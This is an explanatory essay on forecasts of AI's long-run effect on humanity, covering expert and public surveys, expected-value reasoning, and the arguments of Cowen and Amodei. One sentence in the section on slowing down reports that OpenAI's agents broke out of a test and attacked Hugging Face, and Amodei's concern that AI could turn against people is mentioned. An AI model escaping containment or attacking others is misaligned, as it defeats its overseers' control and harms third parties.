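# Will AI's Long-Run Effect on Humanity Be Positive? Forecasts, Fat Tails and Confidence

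## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human intelligence. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether it will leave humanity better or worse off in the long run. The possible benefits range from cheap expertise to cures for most diseases, and the possible harms range from unemployment to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who study the question think there is a non-negligible chance of either extreme.

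Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a 2012–13 survey of experts. Respondents were asked to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers AI researchers gave to nearly the same question in 2023.

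Both teams loosely specified a population (humanity) and a time horizon (the long run), but they didn't tell respondents what to compare AI with or what makes an outcome good. Two people who agree on every fact can still give opposite answers if they assume different populations, horizons, comparisons or standards for a good outcome.

### Compared with what?

The net effect of AI is the difference between human welfare with AI and under some stated alternative, counting all gains and losses. People who argue about whether that effect is positive or negative often have different alternatives in mind.

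One alternative is a world that never builds the most powerful systems. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this world would also be dangerous. Without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human in almost every field), 170,000 people would continue to die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and other new technologies would keep adding to the risk of catastrophe. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, for whom declining is dangerous too. It seems right to include these dangers in the baseline against which AI's effect is judged. But the deaths count against a world without AI only to the extent that AI would prevent them, which is part of what people dispute.

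A second alternative is a world where somebody else builds AI. Cowen (2023), an economist at George Mason University, argued that there is no "ongoing stasis" to preserve, and that if America holds back it will get a "more Chinese" version of the problem of making AI safe. On this comparison, American AI only has to turn out better than a rival's, which is a much lower standard than being good for humanity. The argument works only if the rival would go ahead regardless. Cowen thinks it would, and dismisses international cooperation, arguing that governments can't even make the United Nations work or revive the World Trade Organization. Anyone who thinks a treaty is possible would again be comparing AI with less AI, or with later AI.

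Slower development is the alternative that matters most for policy, and researchers are split on it. Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 38% chose faster, 35% slower and 27% the current speed. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so their answers don't account for the rival in Cowen's argument.

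"Slower" also covers more than one alternative, because two worlds with the same total delay can carry different amounts of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how to pace AI, compares pausing development early to do safety research with pausing for the same time later on. A later pause can be better because stronger models may make the research more productive, and because fewer advances follow that could make its findings obsolete. In one setting of the model, half of what researchers know about safety stops applying with each unit gain in capability. But waiting leaves the world unprotected against the earlier dangers.

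The philosopher Toby Ord also raised a less obvious problem with judging speed in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, published in 2024 by Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI. If faster progress brings every future improvement forward by a year and the date of humanity's end stays fixed, humanity gains. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity goes through the same improvements but has one year less in total, which in Ord's model is always a net loss. Nobody knows which case applies to AI.

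### When, for whom, and by what measure

The time horizon matters because a technology can do harm for a long time before it does good. The online essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* estimates that the bad period after the invention of farming lasted about 10,000 years, and the one after industrialisation closer to 100. The author accepts that both brought great benefits later, but thinks the people alive at the time had no reason to care. The essay is weak evidence because its author admits to having started with the conclusion and taken most of the cases from ChatGPT, but the logical point doesn't depend on those cases. The author offers two-to-one odds that, if AI enthusiasts look back from 2040 on a moderately good future with superintelligence, there will be wide agreement that AI was clearly harmful for some period along the way.

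Forecasts often have no time horizon. In Project Syndicate's *Winners and Losers in the AI Arms Race*, the economist Barry Eichengreen saw no reason why AI shouldn't bring widely shared net benefits, as earlier general-purpose technologies had, but added that no one can say when or where it will transform the economy. His forecast may well be true, but without a date, no amount of bad news could refute it.

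The choice of population can matter even more. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately counts only people who are already alive. He supposes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The verdict can change if we count everyone who might ever live. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that from this wider standpoint even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. In an online discussion of the 2026 paper, he told a critic that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct stance, and that it may be a component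 of a more plausible view.

The remaining term is welfare. It can be measured by length of life or by consumption, but neither covers everything people care about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of AI experts expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, but 68.4% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least a quarter of them hold both views and have decided, perhaps without noticing, that other gains outweigh the harm to relationships. Someone who cared most about relationships could accept all their forecasts of specific effects and still disagree that the overall impact will be positive.

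How much AI changes society is a separate question from whether it improves human welfare. The same panel rated AI on the first question, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. An expert who expects AI to rival agriculture on this scale could expect its effect to be either good or bad.

### Three claims and an invented gamble

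Even with all four terms fixed, "AI will be net positive" can mean three different things:

- A good outcome is more likely than a bad one.
- The expected value is positive, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability.
- The gamble is worth taking.

People often treat these as interchangeable, and an invented example shows why they shouldn't. In this example, each possible outcome has a score in units of human welfare, where zero means that AI made no difference compared with the chosen alternative.

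| Value of outcome | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| +200 | 0% | 1% |
| +1 | 80% | 79% |
| −1 | 15% | 15% |
| −30 | 5% | 5% |
| **Median outcome** | +1 | +1 |
| **Expected value** | −0.85 | +1.14 |

The expected value of gamble A is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability: 0.80 − 0.15 − 1.50 = −0.85. The median outcome is the one with half of the probability on either side of it. Here it is +1, because that outcome alone has 80% of the probability. So gamble A will probably turn out well, but it is a bad bet on average.

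Gamble B moves one percentage point of probability from the +1 outcome to a +200 outcome. The average, which was negative, becomes 2.00 + 0.79 − 0.15 − 1.50 = +1.14, but the median stays the same.

Both gambles have fat tails, meaning their extreme outcomes are likely enough to contribute much or most of the average, so the average is very sensitive to small probabilities. The average changes sign when the chance of the +200 outcome reaches about 0.43%, and it is hard to think of any evidence about AI that could distinguish a 0.3% chance from a 0.6% chance.

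Medians and averages also differ in real data. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do most human professions. The median answer was 2040 and the average was 2081. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the average about forty years past the median.

The average respondent gave a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome, 28% to one good on balance, 17% to neutral, 13% to bad on balance and 18% to extremely bad. Good outcomes total 52% and bad ones 31%, but these likelihoods alone don't determine whether the expected value is positive, because the question didn't ask how good or bad the extremes would be. Suppose the three middle outcomes score +1, 0 and −1. If the extremes score +10 and −10, the expected value is +0.75. If the extremely bad outcome scores −30 instead, the expected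 value is −2.85. These scores are made up, but calculating an expected value from the answers requires assuming some.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and that nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. "Optimist" here describes what these researchers think is likely, and they may or may not think the average outcome is positive.

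A positive average does not by itself make Gamble B worth taking, because the gamble still carries a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. Most people are risk averse, meaning they value a gamble below its average payoff because each further gain adds less to their welfare than the one before. Their willingness to gamble can change sharply with the size of the danger. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a simple model by the economist Charles Jones in which people with a common degree of risk aversion would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption. If the existential risk from AI doubles, their best choice is never to run the AI.

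Launching superintelligence now could be better than never launching it but worse than launching it five years later, once safety research has had time to reduce the risk. In Bostrom's model, the best delay grows with the starting risk, though it usually stays below ten years. An average over outcomes also leaves out the fact that the people who decide to take the risk are a tiny fraction of those who would suffer if it went wrong.

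### Will people remember AI as a net benefit?

A common way to avoid all this is to ask how people will judge AI in hindsight. Cowen comes close to this when discussing the printing press. He grants that it helped bring about the wars of religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but says that anyone redoing world history would still take it "in a heartbeat". Many forecasters similarly predict that people will eventually look back on AI and call it a benefit.

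They probably will, if there are people. But this test leaves out the worlds where nobody survives. Suppose the −30 outcome in gamble A, the one that makes the gamble bad, is extinction. The average value across all worlds is −0.85. Among worlds with survivors, it is +0.68, and about 84% of those worlds had the good outcome.

Other biases have the same effect. Winners leave more of the historical record than losers do, because the literate, the rich and the powerful leave archives. Displaced workers mostly appear only in a census. Later generations also owe their existence to the path history took, which makes them poor judges of whether it should have gone differently.

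People also can't observe what would have happened otherwise. This alone could make a technology look better or worse than it was, since people also fail to notice the deaths it prevented. But someone living comfortably after AI can see that life is better than it was in 2026 without seeing how much better a slower or wiser transition might have made it. Comparing the present with the past is easy, and for most of the last two centuries that comparison has made the technology introduced in between look good.

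So the test is biased towards yes. A forecast that people will remember AI fondly may be reasonable, but it covers only the opinions of survivors, so it is weak evidence that the average over all outcomes is good.

### Four views of the balance

Four broad views dominate the argument. The first is that the benefits will outweigh the harms, even though many people will lose out; Cowen expects the good to "considerably outweigh the bad". The second is that catastrophe is too likely for any positive verdict. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who according to Bostrom see the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom, want a global ban. The third is that survival secures only a small part of the value at stake. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80% but expects the future that follows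 to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones. The fourth is that nobody can foresee the outcome well enough to say whether it will be positive.

A person can hold parts of several of these views. On Bostrom's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, so they don't deny that it could do great good. MacAskill could agree with Cowen that AI will probably make life better than it is now and still think that most of what matters will be lost. Cowen urges America to "take the plunge" and, in the same essay, recommends "radical agnosticism" about where it leads.

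## What AI researchers, forecasters and the public expect

More AI researchers expect AI to do good than expect it to do harm, but the typical researcher puts the chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction at about 10%. Skilled forecasters are less worried about disaster, and the public is more pessimistic than either group. These opinions are mostly relevant to the first of the three claims, that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. They can't establish the expected value, because none of the surveys covered how good or bad the extremes would be.

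### The chance of a catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, it emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. It got 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them, after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake.

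One survey asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records that 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to the same question in 2023.

The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two points, which suggests a much smaller shift in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, and when many answers sit at 5% or 10%, a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

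Whether the expected value of AI is positive can depend on whether we use the median or the mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that avoiding catastrophe brings a gain of 1 and catastrophe a loss of *L*. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value is positive only if *L* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. At the median of 10%, the loss has to be less than 9 times the gain. At the mean of 18.3%, it has to be less than about 4.5 times the gain. The choice of average therefore changes the limit by a factor of about two, regardless of how bad we think extinction is.

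For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel a narrower question: how likely is AI to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population? The panel is a standing group of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The results below come from a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek.

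MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked a third group of experts about a much broader kind of catastrophe. The 272 participants rated 24 areas of risk using the Delphi method, which let them see the group's answers and revise their own.

| Who answered | What counts as a catastrophe | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
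| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Medians 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same as for panel experts | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Medians 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% |
| Delphi experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Five years | At least 10% in each of 18 risk areas |

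Much of the gap between the Delphi experts' far higher figures and the panel's 0.3% by 2030 probably comes from differing definitions. A severe cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Most people would call that a disaster, but it has little bearing on whether AI's long-run effect is positive.

The gap between AI researchers and the panel is harder to explain. The panel gave a lower median even though its question covered any disaster that kills more than 10% of people, not only extinction. Part of the reason may be that the AI Impacts question set no end date and included outcomes where humans permanently lose control but survive. The two groups of respondents also differ, and we can't tell from the medians how much each of these differences contributes.

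An earlier comparison from 2022 separated extinction from lesser catastrophes. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. In both groups, the median for extinction was at most a quarter of the median for catastrophe. An expected-value calculation that treats the panel's 2026 figures as chances of extinction therefore probably overstates the panel's estimate of that risk.

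When the institute told its 2026 panel to assume rapid AI progress, both experts and superforecasters roughly doubled their probabilities of catastrophe. The panel's estimates therefore depend partly on how fast its members expect AI to improve, and someone who thinks they are wrong about that has a reason to adjust the estimates.

### Whether the effect will be good

Of the survey measures, Müller and Bostrom's scale of five outcomes comes closest to the first claim. AI Impacts adopted nearly the same scale in 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of its questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so comparisons within the series are reasonable.

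Comparisons with Müller and Bostrom are much less reliable. They asked about machines that match a typical person in most professions, whereas AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. More capable machines could plausibly make both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes more likely.

The best-known results also measure different things, so comparing them can't establish whether opinion has changed. Müller and Bostrom's 52% is the average probability of a good outcome, while the 68.3% from 2023 is the share of researchers who leaned optimistic. If every respondent had given 52% to good outcomes and 31% to bad ones, 100% of them would have counted as optimists on the second measure.

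Few AI researchers in 2023 were confident about whether AI's long-run effect would be good or bad. About 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Many pessimists hedged, as the optimists did. Grace and colleagues found that 59% of pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. A researcher can switch between optimist and pessimist by shifting a few percentage points of probability, without changing their mind about what is possible.

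A more recent but much smaller survey found less optimism. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be very good or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

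Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The question format also explains part of the drop from 68.3% to 48.5%. A researcher who assigns 35% to good outcomes, 25% to bad and 40% to neutral counts as an optimist in the AI Impacts survey, but might well pick neutral if allowed only one answer. Optimists outnumber pessimists in both surveys.

The best-known figures on "overall impact" cover only the United States over the next 20 years. In the spring of 2026, 69.8% of the panel's superforecasters expected a somewhat or very positive impact, compared with 57.5% of its experts and 42.0% of its public members. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected a positive impact over 20 years.

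A positive answer to this question could be correct even if the long run is terrible. AI could enrich America for 20 years and then cause a catastrophe, or benefit Americans at the expense of everyone else. The answer is also ambiguous between two of the three claims. Some people may mean that a positive impact is the most likely result, and others may have tried to average over everything that could happen.

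### What the public thinks

Pew's experts and the panel's experts agree almost exactly, but the two public figures differ by 25 percentage points, more than the 15.5-point gap between the panel's own experts and its public. Differences in the answer options or in who took part seem the most likely explanation. Members of the panel's public group have signed up to answer long surveys about AI, which most people would not do. A change in mood between the two surveys is unlikely to explain the gap, since other polls suggest Americans have become more negative. Vesti.bg's *AI не успява да спечели доверието на хората* describes a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a much larger share than the year before.

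The public members of the panel were also less hopeful than the experts about specific effects. Only 36.9% of the public expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 58.3% of the experts, and 39% of the public expected it to make people worse at them. The public was about as pessimistic as the experts about AI's effect on relationships.

Many people outside the field take extinction seriously. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and an average of 12% thought this almost certain. The middle answers can't be compared with the experts' probabilities, because one person's "moderate risk" might be 1% and another's 30%.

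### Whether to slow down

Less evidence bears on the third claim, that the gamble is worth taking. The most relevant survey questions are about the pace of AI progress. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year.

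Cybernews found more support for restraint in October 2026. In its survey, 39.2% of researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. The first two groups together make up the majority for slowing or stopping that Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

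Researchers may have changed their minds between the two surveys, since AI Impacts gathered its answers long before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. But the results may also differ because Cybernews asked only about the most advanced systems and surveyed a different, far smaller group. An earlier survey of researchers, reported by Tech Brew (2025), had already found that four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour.

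The public leans the same way. In each of the six countries Public First surveyed, between 45% and 51% wanted a pause in building more powerful systems, and between 31% and 40% wanted to continue. Americans in a September 2026 poll wanted to slow AI but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. Someone could hold that position because they think AI is worth the risk and the odds would improve with time, or because they think it isn't worth the risk but nobody can stop it. Questions about pace don't distinguish between these views, so they are only a rough guide to whether respondents think AI is worth the risk.

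### Who answered and who didn't

AI Impacts' latest survey had a 10% response rate, so its results could differ greatly from the views of everyone invited. About 760 researchers, or 51% of those who answered, gave catastrophe a chance of at least 10%. If everyone who didn't answer would have given a lower chance, the share among all those invited would be about 4%. If they would all have given at least 10%, it would be about 96%. Both extremes are implausible, but the survey data alone can't rule them out.

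The organisers checked for this problem in the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that worried and unworried members of each group were equally likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argued in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the surveys' methods.

Self-selection can greatly skew a survey's results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Their median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend and partly to changes in the wording, answer format and date. AI Impacts invited a defined list of authors, so self-selection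 surely biased its results much less.

It's unclear which way the surveys are biased. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the extinction question for encouraging the fears it was meant to measure, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of the questions. If many sceptics also declined, the results overstate how worried researchers are. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

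The sample probably also contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have published less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. These researchers may know the most about the newest systems. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

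Including more company staff would therefore probably raise the expected size of AI's effects. It might raise the probability of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes and leave it unclear which is more likely. Interviews with company insiders can't settle this either. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees. Several gave high chances of extinction, but the organisers admit that they found people through their own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

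Professional interest could make experts more optimistic about AI. Pew defined experts as people in the United States whose work relates to AI and who had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024. Of these, 73% expected AI to be good for jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* likened asking them to asking a salesman about his health tonic. The comparison is unfair to the experts, who know more about the technology than the average adult, but people who have built a career on AI have an obvious reason to hope it turns out well.

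### How much the wording matters

AI researchers give very different answers to similar questions. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2042. When the team asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. It's hard to see why automating every occupation should take another 56 years after HLMI, and the organisers don't know why the gap is so large. Answers about the value of AI could depend just as much on wording, since respondents have probably spent less time thinking about that subject.

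Researchers also answer open questions differently from closed ones. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when describing their concerns in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* also reports that a larger group worried about controlling future advanced AI, and that researchers mostly wrote about how people use today's systems.

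This is consistent with the 10% median, because someone can give extinction a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about a harm they consider nearly certain. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping to spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. But people answer an open question with what is already on their minds, while those asked for a probability have to give a number for something they may never have considered. So the 10% figure is good evidence that many researchers won't dismiss the risk, but much weaker evidence that the risk is near 10%.

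### Expertise in what?

Knowing how to build AI doesn't obviously qualify anyone to predict its effects on wages, governments or friendships. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to address this by recruiting more widely. The 277 experts in its *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. This is a better mix for a question about society, but no group, in the survey or outside it, has a record of predicting how a new technology will change human welfare over generations.

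Experts also disagree about matters much closer to their own work. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median was 60%, but a quarter gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts, which a median doesn't show, came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

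The panel has also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In its spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Progress may have slowed after that, but most of the predicted gain had arrived with more than seven months of the year left.

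Superforecasters earned their name on questions whose outcomes are now known, but no question about AI's long-run effect on humanity has been settled. Their record is still a reason to take their lower estimates of catastrophe seriously, since habits such as starting from base rates and avoiding extreme claims have served them well. Those habits may work less well for an event with no close precedent.

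Some researchers prefer not to give a number. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%, others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate. A survey that accepts only percentages either leaves out the last group or records numbers they don't think they can justify.

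## The view that benefits will outweigh harms despite many losers

Survey answers show what people expect from AI, but they don't show why. The usual case for a good outcome begins with history. Put as strongly as possible, it has four premises:

1. Major technologies have raised human welfare in the long run, including those that did great harm on the way.
2. AI is a major technology.
3. Cheap intelligence will let people cure, make and learn things that would otherwise take far longer or never happen.
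4. Societies adapt to the harms that new technologies do.

On this view, AI's benefits will probably outweigh its harms, although many people will lose out. The historical premises support this even if nobody can name a benefit in advance, and the premise about cheap intelligence supports it even if AI is unlike any earlier technology, so an opponent has to answer both arguments. But both depend on societies adapting, because a society that can't cope with the harms may never reach the benefits.

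### The printing press

Cowen would choose to have the printing press again, despite the wars and ideologies it helped to spread, because he credits it with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions. He likewise argues that humanity was right to use fire, even though it can kill people. Nobody foresaw the consequences of either, so the good results evidently didn't depend on planning.

He also thinks AI feels so alarming because most Americans since the Second World War have lived in relative safety and without radical technological change. He thinks people who have never lived through such change can hardly imagine it. He expects AI to bring it, with fortunes rising and falling and a large absolute amount of harm.

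His forecast that the good will considerably outweigh the bad applies only to the end of technological calm. He explicitly leaves out the possible end of American dominance, and he hopes AI will prolong that dominance. If AI instead helped a rival overtake the United States, his forecast wouldn't cover the result.

Cowen was still an optimist in 2025. In *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human*, written with Avital Balwit of the AI company Anthropic, he expected AI to help people flourish. But he put much more emphasis on the crisis of identity they would face as machines outdid them at intellectual work, a worry few people had in the age of Gutenberg.

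### What cheap intelligence could bring

The comparison with printing gives little idea of what AI's benefits would be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to describe them in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what the next five to ten years would look like if everything went right. The essay is therefore much stronger evidence of how good AI's effects could be than of how likely a good outcome is.

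His most detailed argument is about biology, where he used to work. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a lack of talent limits these discoveries more than a lack of money. The same few researchers often make several of them, and some could have come much sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes in general. If AI made such discoveries ten times as frequent, the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress would take 5 to 10 years.

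He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. But he thinks drug trials would delay progress less than people expect, since most trials are slow because most drugs barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months.

| Area | What he thinks possible | What could limit it |
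|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains |
| Cancer | Falls of 95% or more in deaths and new cases | Rare and difficult cancers |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Existing damage, which may be very hard to reverse |
| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure |
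| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Slow experiments, since ageing takes decades |
| Health in the poorest countries | Arrival of perhaps half of AI's health benefits | Logistics, corruption and distrust of treatments |
| Growth in poorer countries | 20% a year, as a "dream scenario" | Weak institutions and sceptical governments |

Amodei also names five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Human constraints make him less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to help peace or democracy, since it can serve either side of a conflict and could greatly improve propaganda and surveillance. AI's net effect depends on all of these areas, so confidence about medicine alone isn't enough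 to conclude that the effect will be positive.

Amodei puts income per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 and thinks that growth of 20% a year, a dream scenario, would bring it to China's current level in five to ten years. That timeline is optimistic even at this growth rate. Ignoring population growth, income per person would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's is roughly $13,000, so catching up would take the whole decade and perhaps a little longer.

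Lockwood, in notes on the essay, objects that much of the world still lacks existing medicine, which implies that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor. Everyone could be better off even if the gap widened, but Lockwood is right that inventing a cure doesn't get it to the people who need it. Amodei partly agrees, saying it would be a terrible moral failure if AI did little for poor countries, but he hopes that better inventions will be easier to deliver. For example, a malaria vaccine that people need only once is much simpler to distribute than a drug they need every time they catch the disease.

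How much these cures count in AI's favour also depends on the alternative. Amodei thinks human biologists would make the same progress unaided within 50 to 100 years, so the benefit of AI is that the cures come decades earlier. Bostrom gives a rate of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. If the cures prevented half of those deaths and arrived 50 years early, they would save about 1.5 billion lives. But if the alternative is building the same AI ten years later, the figure drops to about 300 million, which is still huge but a much weaker argument for accepting a high risk of extinction to get the cures sooner.

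### Amodei's doubts about adaptation

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei turns to the dangers he had mostly left out before. He worries that AI systems could turn against people, that terrorists or dictators could misuse them, and that they could disrupt the economy even if nobody used them as weapons. He still says "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. But on jobs, he now rejects much of the usual argument that societies will adapt.

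That reason is the history of farming. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Machines first made farmers more productive and then replaced most of them. People moved into factories and later offices, and wages rose as they did. Amodei accepts this account but would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same path.

He gives four reasons. AI is improving too quickly for workers to retrain. It can also do so many kinds of mental work that a graduate who can't find a job in finance may see AI doing the entry-level work in law and consulting too. It seems to overtake the least able workers first, and ability is harder to change than skills. Finally, developers quickly fix the weaknesses that would otherwise leave some work to humans.

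Speed alone would only make the transition more painful, as Amodei acknowledges. The breadth of AI's abilities is the more serious long-run problem. Displaced farmers could find work in factories because the machines that replaced them couldn't do factory jobs. If AI can also learn whatever new jobs appear, there may be none left for displaced workers to take. In 2024 Amodei hoped that people would stay useful for some time, though not forever, by specialising in whatever AI did relatively badly. By 2026 he stressed that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with them not worthwhile.

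A society can lose most of its jobs without becoming worse off, as long as people get a share of what the machines produce. Adaptation then becomes a political problem. Amodei suggests progressive taxation, large-scale philanthropy, and companies that keep paying employees whose work no longer has economic value. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings. But Amodei describes the economic remedies as ways to buy time.

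He also fears that the wealth AI creates could damage the political system that has to share it out. John D. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about 2% of American GDP, or about $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion in January 2026, before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. If the economy stops needing most people's labour, they also lose some of their power to make demands of the rich. Political institutions are also slow to act, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

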